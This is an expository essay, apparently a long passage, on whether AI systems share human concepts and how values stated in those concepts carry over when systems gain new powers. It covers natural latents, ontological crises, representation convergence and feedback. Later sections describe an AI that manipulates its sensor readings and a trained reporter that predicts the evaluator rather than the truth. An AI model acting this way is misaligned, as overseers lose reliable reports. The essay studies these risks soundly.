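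Soto concludes that natural summaries depend on which differences an observer can detect, and Wentworth agrees. This resembles Jaynes's view that two experimenters can assign different entropies to one microstate. But Wentworth doesn't think the dependence lasts. An agent with broad goals often finds out late what it will need, like a player in a board game that reveals its winning condition halfway through, so it benefits from learning many summaries and picking up new ones as needed. Wentworth claims that people can already do this with basically any natural abstraction, and he expects that the AI systems that matter most will be able to as well.

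Soto adds that agents can build instruments. People can't see infrared light, but with a thermal camera they can reason about heat patterns almost as if they saw them. Two agents that keep extending their senses might come to distinguish much the same things. Soto finds this reasonable but would like quantitative arguments for it. In the comments, he says a world could exist in which two very different ways of describing it are both useful, so we have to examine the details of our own world to know whether it is like that.

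Wentworth's argument about the molecule also assumes that nobody interferes with the gas. An agent that could hold the molecule in place could predict its later position very well, because collisions would no longer carry it off. The position would then be worth tracking, and pressure would give no information about it. The agent might need better senses to catch the molecule, but it would be able to predict the position because it was holding the molecule in place.

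### From seeing infrared to moving atoms

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another online post, argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. It lists similarities in senses, surroundings, goals, and constraints such as memory. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue that an otherwise identical system with a colour camera would.

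The post tests constraints and goals with a simple game on a board of 36 black or white pixels. An agent moves a cursor, can flip the pixel under it, and at the end scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for every pixel, while a program that has to be short needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the points depended instead on the outer rim and the inner square, a short program would need those categories. The post concludes that the hypothesis, if it requires all four similarities, comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

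The post doesn't vary what the agents can do, but its game is easy to adapt. Suppose one agent can flip only whole columns and another only whole rows, and call a pixel "right" if it earns a point. The first agent needs to know which columns have fewer than three right pixels, because flipping those columns raises its score. The second needs to know which rows have fewer than three. Two boards can have the same low-scoring columns but different low-scoring rows, or the reverse, so the agents' partitions cross-cut. Yet both agents see the same board, want the same score and may have the same memory.

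In a comment on the post, a defender of the hypothesis accepted that agents need mostly the same environment to converge, but argued that different senses only delay convergence. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Agents with different goals or constraints should also converge, provided that those goals or constraints reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire them. An agent could avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but that would take far too much data or computation.

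This reply works less well for acting than for sensing. The agent that flips columns could easily learn to count right pixels in rows, but it has no use for the count. Understanding a variable also doesn't give an agent the power to change it. People understand how the Moon causes tides, for example, but can't move the Moon. The reply does partly apply to acting, since people have greatly extended their powers and can even move single atoms. But an agent may understand a power and still lack the energy, speed or permission to use it.

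A new power, unlike a new sense, can also make old concepts less reliable. A thermal camera adds a variable without making the others less reliable. But a device that warms only the air around a thermostat makes the thermostat reading a worse guide to comfort, even for people who don't know about the device.

Another comment on *Abstractions are not Natural* does argue from action. It claims that a few levers in the environment control much of what happens in the long run, so agents with long-term goals will want to control the same ones. Electricity supplies might be an example. If the argument is right, capable agents' repertoires might converge, at least roughly. But the comment offers no evidence that the levers are few, and agents could control the same lever with very different precision.

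According to a third comment, two agents with different goals playing on the same board each need the other's categories to predict its moves. An AI system that works among people has the same reason to learn human categories. It might then use them to predict people but choose its own actions using quite different ones.

### When a concept is guaranteed to translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers rather than observes. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two batches of flips of the same bent coin, with the coin's bias as the latent. Alice's latent, Λᴬ, may look nothing like Bob's, Λᴮ.

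The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ together.
2. Mediation: once an agent's latent is known, X₁ says nothing more about X₂. That is, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) for both Λᴬ and Λᴮ.

A latent satisfies the redundancy condition if either observable alone is enough to work it out:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Under the theorem's two assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

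The "if" half holds because redundancy makes Λᴬ information that X₁ and X₂ share. By mediation, everything they share must go through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

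If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, Bob's may draw finer distinctions but can't group together cases that hers separates. For natural latents, the theorem therefore rules out concepts that cut across each other, which is the worse way for two sets of concepts to differ. It doesn't show that Bob's latent is easy to translate. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

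The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Both batches will almost always have the same majority, heads or tails, unless the bias is close to one half. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem's error bound then implies that knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority.

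Many connections have no natural latent, even approximately. For instance, the heights of two sisters are related, but you can't infer their shared genes and upbringing from either height alone. The theorem gives no guarantee for concepts that explain connections like this one.

### Heating half the gas

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, two chunks some distance apart have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives practically no further information about the state of the other. Any latent that explains the connection between the chunks must therefore determine their temperature.

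Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss what happens if someone acts on the gas. Suppose its temperature is equally likely to be 18, 20 or 22°C. An agent then heats the first chunk to 30°C, whatever its temperature was before, and leaves the second alone.

| | Nobody acts | The agent heats the first chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the first chunk | 18, 20 or 22°C | 30°C |
| Temperature of the second chunk | Same as the first | 18, 20 or 22°C |
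| Uncertainty about the second after measuring the first | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Latent needed to connect the chunks | The shared temperature | None |

The intervention has made the chunks independent, so redundancy fails and Bob can account for them without a latent. A variable that was natural when everyone only observed is no longer natural.

The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the shared temperature. If Bob plans to heat the chunk and Alice doesn't expect it, they disagree about the observables. If both expect it, they agree about the observables, but the temperature they used to share is no longer a natural latent.

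Some of the old concept survives. If heat spreads slowly, each chunk of gas keeps its own temperature for a while, and that temperature is a natural latent between the chunk's state now and its state a few seconds later. Bob therefore has reason to track two temperatures instead of the one Alice tracked. If nobody heats the gas again, it evens out and a single temperature describes it again. So the human concept "the temperature of the gas" is most likely to fail for an agent that acts faster than the gas can settle, such as a ventilation program that adjusts its vents every second.

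### Including actions in the predictions

One possible repair is to add a record of the agent's actions to both observables, so that anyone who examines either chunk also learns whether the heater ran. A natural latent then exists again, consisting of whether the heater ran and, if it didn't, the shared temperature. If the heater did run, the only temperature information this latent provides is that the first chunk is at 30°C.

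The repair works better when a heater raises the first chunk's temperature by exactly 10°C. Anyone who reads the record can subtract 10 from the first chunk's temperature to get the second chunk's, so the original temperature remains part of a natural latent. Whether temperature still links the chunks therefore depends on whether the action preserves or erases the old information.

A record of actions creates a new problem for agents that can take different actions. Alice and Bob now have to agree on how often the heater runs, but Alice may think it has no chance of running if she can't use it herself. We can avoid this by asking them to agree only on what would happen after each sequence of actions, not how likely the actions are.

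*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, which are models with hidden states. For each state and action, a transducer gives the probabilities of the next state and of an output. Its interface is the list of output probabilities for every sequence of actions. In one example, the output alternates between 0 and 1 while the agent chooses "continue", and choosing "stay" freezes the system for a step. Two hidden states are enough to model this, but a wasteful four-state model makes the same predictions.

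If all the models with a given interface reduced to a single smallest one, agents that agreed on the interface would have a shared core. Transducers in general don't reduce this way, and Cifuentes shows that they still don't when small errors are allowed. Two restricted kinds, predictive and linear transducers, do have a unique smallest model. In predictive transducers, the last state, the action and the output determine the next state. Linear transducers represent states as points in a vector space and allow negative "probabilities". Cifuentes proves that, under certain conditions, the smallest models of these kinds are approximately alike even if the agents' interfaces differ slightly.

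These results cover agents that act, but each interface has a fixed set of actions. If "stay" were the only action in the example, the system would never leave its first state, and the smallest model would have one state instead of two. Agents therefore have a reason to converge if they model the same actions, whether or not they can all perform them. People could model an AI system's actions, but only if they knew what those actions were. Even agents with the same actions can form different concepts in practice, as AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas about chess showed.

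### Do trained networks grow alike?

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online post on the hypothesis's implications, treats it as mainly an empirical claim and suggests looking for evidence in different human cultures and in neural networks. The best-known evidence from networks is associated with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their central claim, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), was that networks come to represent data more similarly as they get better at their tasks.

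Researchers can measure this similarity with a collection of captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that an image network represents most similarly. They then find the ten captions that a language network represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and count how many belong to the same ten pictures. More matches mean that the two networks represent more of the same items as similar.

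Cifuentes lists three possible reasons for convergence. Training may favour simple representations, larger networks may have more representations in common to choose from, and fewer representations may work for many tasks at once than for a single task. The third reason is relevant when agents gain new actions, because each one can add things that an agent has to predict. This leads to convergence if the agents gain the same actions, but if only one agent gains an action, its representations may diverge from the others'.

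Researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls it overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that shuffled data produce by chance. After the correction, convergence on measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were.

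According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), image and text networks agree less about which items are nearest to each other as the number of items grows, while agreement between networks of the same type is much more stable. Image and text networks agree well on broad classes but less on the ordering within a class. Recent language models also don't keep growing closer to vision models as they get better at reasoning. These results suggest that the networks share rough groupings more than a single detailed structure.

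Most of these comparisons involve networks that only observe. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, extended the idea to robots by measuring whether scenes and instructions that a model represents similarly also come with similar robot arm movements. Across 12 models, those with more overlap between the two kinds of similarity tended to succeed at more tasks, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was nearly the same for recordings of two arms with different joints.

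As a check, Xie and colleagues took three models for two-armed robots and compared them with recordings of a single arm. The correlation with success fell from 0.999 to 0.246. We'd expect this if a representation that suits one body suits a very different one less well. But with only three models, a single model can change the correlation a great deal, and the two sets of recordings may have differed in more than the number of arms.

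Models that recognise actions and models that perform them also learn somewhat similar representations. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) compared one model of each kind, trained separately, and found that two linear mappings were enough to tell with more than 60% accuracy whether their representations belonged to the same action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found that predictors built on different vision networks grew more alike when they all learned to predict how a state would change, although their architectures limited how similar they became. Because the first study compared models with different tasks and the second compared predictors with different starting networks, we can't learn from either what happens when one agent can change something that another can't.

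### Shared data and human scales

Most of today's networks learn from pictures and text made by people, so their similarity may come from people rather than from the structure of the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares the similarity between networks to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look very different. Likewise, similar learners in similar surroundings may form similar concepts, while a different kind of learner may not.

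The essay considers what aliens would have in common with people and which concepts we should expect them to share.

| What they share with people | Concepts to expect |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes |
| A similar size and surroundings to act in | Liquids, containers, tools, obstacles |
| Data about human life | Chairs, money, promises |

In the essay, "scale" refers to roughly a metre, a second and a kilogram. Current AI systems have plenty of human data, so we should expect them to know about chairs and money regardless of what they can do. But a system that controlled single molecules, or acted thousands of times a second, would no longer share the human scale of action. It would know from human text what a container is, but it might have little use for the category in its own work.

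One commenter on the essay objects that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, because every agent benefits from predicting well and from saving time and memory. The commenter adds that if convergence needed more than this, the claim would be too weak to be interesting. These pressures favour compact summaries, but in the three-bit world, agents that predicted well and saved memory could still keep different bits because they used different actions.

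The essay's most useful example comes from image classifiers. A classifier and a person usually agree on which ordinary photographs show an apple. But someone who can adjust every pixel can add faint noise that makes the classifier label the apple a toaster with high confidence, while people still see an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, which made them much harder to fool. The changes that did fool them also made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow.

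The agreement between people and the first classifiers therefore held only for the kind of image that cameras produce. Intervening on individual pixels creates images outside that range, much as heating one chunk of gas creates a state that never occurs at equilibrium. Tests of convergence that use ordinary photographs can't measure whether two systems would still agree about images made this way.

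## What becomes of values stated in human categories?

If an AI system's categories refine the human ones, it can work out which states count as healthy, but an instruction like "keep the patients healthy" may not determine which of those states to prefer. If the two sets of categories cross-cut, the system may be unable to tell some healthy states from unhealthy ones. The system's actions can also make an indicator, such as the thermostat reading, a poor guide to what people care about.

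### Carrying a goal over to a new model

Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses this example to introduce the ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces the model that its goal refers to.

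An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, which don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc rejects this because people who build agents care about the world, and an agent might learn to manipulate the readings instead.

He proposes translating the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. A function U gives the utility (desirability) of each state in O₀. A map φ assigns to each state in O₁ a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution.

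To choose φ, de Blanc compares what the models predict about the results of actions. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices with which the old and new models predict the next state after action x. A second map, φ⁻¹, translates old states into new ones, though it needn't be an exact inverse of φ. The aim is

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ, for every action x

Suppose we translate a state in the new model into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that result back. The answer should be nearly the same as predicting it directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. This is an approximate form of bisimulation.

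De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The last column of the table applies his map to a goal he doesn't consider.

| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
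|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About ½ |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected. The other goal, the third of four squares, is harder to carry over because that square is both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, these are squares 4 and 3. The map favours square 4, but only because of how the two models fit together. Whoever set the goal may have meant square 3, or may never have had to choose between them.

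De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would take too much computation. It also assumes that the agent has the same actions and sensors in both models, which is false when an agent gains new powers. If the agent learned to jump two squares at once, the old model would have no prediction about jumping to compare with the new model's. De Blanc leaves the replacement of sensors and motors to later work.

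### Model splintering

A category can also break down while an agent's model stays the same, because something new has appeared in the world. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the family of problems that includes both cases "model splintering". *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an online guide to writing on the subject, describes it as features no longer making sense because the model of the world has changed. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a paper Armstrong co-wrote, describes it more broadly as features or concepts shifting as the world changes.

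Their proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept defined in one context to a more general one. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives two examples. Someone who learns special relativity has to decide what to do with the old concept of mass, and a program that detects hot dogs has to classify a photograph of a new combination of sausage and bread. In the first example the model has changed, whereas in the second the model is the same but the object is new. Doctors faced the second kind of case when ventilators led to patients with a heartbeat but no brain function.

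When a category splinters, two rules that agreed in every case people had met start to disagree. For example, "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" pick out the same place in a row of four, but different places in a row of five. Franklin and colleagues call splintering ubiquitous. That may be an overstatement, since many new tools leave old categories unchanged, as microwave ovens did with "hot".

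### A value on three bits

Suppose people in the three-bit world value the states in which x₁ and x₂ are both 1. These are 110 and 111, two of the eight equally likely microstates. An agent that tracks all three bits can judge every state correctly. An agent that stores only x₁ and x₃ is right whenever x₁ is 0 but has to guess when x₁ is 1, so its accuracy is at most

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

An agent that stored nothing and always answered "not valued" would also be right 75% of the time, because six of the eight states have no value. Knowing x₁ does help an agent find valued states, since it rules out four of the eight states. But two of the remaining four still have no value to people. By the measure of how much of one partition another preserves, the agent keeps about 38% of the distinction between valued and other states.

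This failure is easy to repair if the agent can look at x₂ again before it acts, but it is serious if the agent acts on its summary without checking x₂ again.

An agent that tracks all three bits has a different problem. Suppose people can only swap bits 1 and 2. That swap never changes whether both bits are 1, so people can't bring about the states they value and have good reason to ask for help from a system that can also swap bits 1 and 3. Starting from 011, the system swaps bits 1 and 3 to reach 110. Starting from 101, it needs both swaps and also reaches 110. Swaps don't change the number of 1s, so whenever the system produces a valued state, it turns the third bit from 1 to 0.

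Do people mind losing the third bit? Their own swap never affects it, so in every choice they have faced, x₃ was the same whatever they did. Suppose that how much they value a state is really

V = x₁x₂ + c·x₃

where c is how much they care about the third bit. They would make the same choices among their own options whatever c was. If c is 0, taking the world from 011 to 110 raises V from 0 to 1. If c is 2, it lowers V from 2 to 1.

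People had no practical reason to put x₃ in an instruction, though they might have mentioned it anyway, since people can care about things they can't change, such as the weather. They may also have had no reason to form an opinion about it. If they never formed one, c has no value yet, and the system can't discover one by studying what they have said or done.

A system that infers values from behaviour can also go wrong when people don't know what they are able to do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the route is open will conclude she prefers fast food.

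In simulated mazes of this kind, a program that inferred only preferences inferred the wrong ones with high confidence when walkers didn't know about the shortcuts. A program that also inferred what each walker believed about the shortcuts got the preferences right. One hundred people who watched the same routes made judgements closer to the second program's.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse a system can do at the real task if it ignores what people believe about their options:

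gap ≤ γ · R / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the discount factor for each step of delay, and D is the largest difference between an action's true results and the results the person expects. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, even D = 0.01 allows a gap of 0.9. This bound is for the worst case, so the usual error may be smaller.

### Lowering a patient's pain

The instruction "Lower the patient's pain" could become ambiguous in the same way. Pain involves a sensation, the distress it causes, the memory of it and what the patient tells the doctor. When someone takes a tablet for a headache, all of these usually improve together. If an AI system controlled a range of drugs and a brain implant, and could change these four things separately, it could be unclear which of them the instruction covered.

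| What the system does | Sensation | Distress | What the patient later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the inflammation that causes the pain | Falls | Falls | Less pain |
| Makes the patient indifferent to the sensation | Unchanged | Falls | Pain that doesn't matter |
| Keeps the patient unconscious | None | None | Nothing |
| Erases the memory of each painful minute | Unchanged | Unchanged | No pain |

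Medicine already has rough versions of some of these, such as sedatives that can leave patients with no memory of a short procedure. But a doctor who gives the instruction to a nurse doesn't have to say which rows are acceptable, because the nurse has few ways to carry it out and knows which ones doctors usually mean.

"Pain" therefore fails the consistency test for this system, much as total cholesterol does for someone who can choose among several drugs. Doctors could find out which components of cholesterol mattered by counting heart attacks. But people care about pain for its own sake, so there may be no further outcome that would show which row counts as success.

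The online essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises a similar difficulty about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Even within a single value system, different ways of extending its concepts to this question might give different answers, and perhaps none of them is uniquely correct. People may still want an AI system to extend their concepts as they would themselves, although they may not have a clear idea of how they would do it.

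### Restricting what the system may do

Developers could limit the system to interventions that keep the human variables consistent. In the hospital, these might be drugs that reduce sensation and distress together without affecting memory. The instruction would then be about as clear as when a doctor gives it to a nurse.

Forbidding an intervention means giving up whatever it could have achieved. In the three-bit world, forbidding the 1–3 swap protects the third bit, but the system can then never produce a state that people value. A hospital with the same policy would have nothing new to offer patients whom ordinary painkillers don't help.

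Designers also have to know in advance which interventions to forbid. Consistency depends on the effects people think to check, and torcetrapib raised blood pressure without its designers intending it. Even a list of safe interventions may not be enough for categories that rely on the usual mix of microstates, because a system can change that mix by using familiar actions in unusual proportions.

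### Keeping distinctions the system doesn't need

A second possibility is to make the system track the distinctions people care about even if they are useless to it. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, an online post, argues that values require this but the rest of a system's model does not. A system might predict events better by modelling atoms directly and dropping concepts like "human" and "money". That is acceptable in a model used only for prediction, because experience can show whether the change was an improvement. No experiment can show whether a change to the system's values was an improvement, so something in the system has to keep serving as the concept "human" whether or not it helps with prediction.

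This leaves less capacity for other things. The agent with two bits of memory could store x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁ and x₃, but its accuracy at its own task would fall from 95% to 80%. A third bit would let it store all three, though learning an extra distinction also takes data and training.

Another drawback, according to the post, is that a method for extending human concepts to new situations would probably work for other concepts too, so it would make systems more capable in general. The author still favours developing such a method early, while systems are weaker.

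Tracking x₂ also doesn't show how much people care about x₃. Developers can only require a system to preserve distinctions that someone has thought of, and a new capability may make a different distinction matter.

### Putting new cases to people

The system could instead stop and ask a person. Someone who learns that the only way to reach 110 is to give up the third bit can say whether it is worth it. Asking takes people's time, and a system with many new powers could produce far more cases than anyone can review. The system also has to recognise which cases are new in a way that matters.

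People often find it hard to say what they mean, even in familiar tasks. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes someone who asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The person wants bold shapes and little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable interpretation of the request. The person then has to guess what the system understood differently. Asking for a "less childish" poster might fix the colours, miss the real problem or spoil something that was already right.

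They propose that the system show which features it is considering, such as colour and typography, so that the person can correct the list. They don't assume that the list accurately describes what happens inside the system. The person with the poster already had a preference to convey, but a patient asked about indifference to pain may be considering it for the first time.

Answers also depend on how someone describes the case. *Value generalisation 2* retells the story in which Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. If listeners had heard only that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale and rather stupid fellow by the neck, they would probably have judged the fellow human. Similarly, "the patient will no longer mind the pain" and "the implant will suppress the patient's distress" could describe the same treatment but get different answers.

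*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows exactly what such answers can leave undetermined. Lang and Forré assume that a person judges an outcome by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The person's feedback depends on the features the outcome seems to have, which may differ from those it has. In one example, a person judges four blocks of computer code.

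| Code block | Security flaw | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth block has a security flaw that the person doesn't notice. The weight for security flaws is multiplied by zero every time, so the feedback would be the same whether the person hated flaws or loved them. A system trained to fit the feedback could end up treating flaws as desirable. The third bit raises the same problem, because c makes no difference to any choice people have faced.

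Showing the person one more block, with a flaw they notice, is enough to determine the weight. This works even if the person still misjudges the fourth block, as long as the system knows what the person believes about each block. New cases therefore help only if they vary the right feature in a way people can see.

### What feedback can't settle

Sometimes people can't see the feature at all and have to rely on the system to tell them about it. Training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things its questioners can't observe, is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honest reporting.

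Suppose developers train a system to say whether a patient is in pain, and an evaluator marks each answer using the patient's own report. If every report in training is accurate, two rules earn the same reward:

- Say whether the patient is in pain.
- Say what the evaluator will conclude.

The rules give different results if the system later uses an implant that changes what patients report but not what they feel. The system would classify the patient as still in pain if it had learned the first rule and as fine if it had learned the second, and the evaluator would agree with the second classification.

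The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Instead of an honest agent, such a method may produce one that predicts the evaluator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it wouldn't apply to a method that could examine the inner workings of the two agents and select the honest one.

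The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Then, under some further conditions, such as the agent's answers affecting nothing but the reward, every optimal agent predicts the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues represent every change of circumstances as an intervention. Gaining new powers is therefore one way a system can leave the range of cases in which the evaluator was reliable. Asking people about new cases works worst for interventions that also affect how people find out what happened.

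The theorem assumes that developers and agent share the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. It therefore applies to the agent that tracks all three bits, but not to the one that dropped x₂. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model.

### Can't a capable system just learn what people mean?

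Many people would object that a capable system can model human categories no matter which variables it plans with. A system that plans a treatment in terms of single nerve cells could still know what patients mean by pain, because it has read what they write about pain and has to predict what they will say. If a concept is a natural latent, a theorem guarantees that the system's own variables determine it.

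Lang and Forré provide formal support for this view. If the same linear map turns the system's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened, then the system's model can represent any values that the person's features can express. If the feedback also leaves nothing undetermined in the system's model, the system can recover those values without knowing which features the person uses. They suggest, but haven't tested, building such models from large AI models, since researchers can already map some of these models' internal activity linearly onto features that people understand.

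However, a richer model may need more feedback. Lang and Forré prove that feedback leaves at least as much undetermined in the system's model as in the person's. In the three-bit world, an agent with a separate weight for each microstate must learn eight weights. People who look only at x₁ and x₂ can give at most four different judgements, which isn't enough to determine all eight weights.

The usual reply to the objection is that a system can model a concept without pursuing it, just as a burglar can understand property law and still steal. Friedl and colleagues make the point formally: an agent can have an entirely accurate model of the world and still have learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* likewise argues that it does people no good if a system works out their values and then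 follows different ones. The post recommends that the system's goals include a way of extending human values from the start, but doesn't describe an algorithm for doing so.

The objection is most convincing about missing categories, because a capable system that has dropped x₂ can relearn it once someone asks about it, and its unusual powers don't prevent this. It is less convincing about cases that people have never considered. A system with a perfect model of a patient might predict that the patient would accept the implant under one description and refuse it under another. To do what the patient would choose, the system would then have to decide which description to use.
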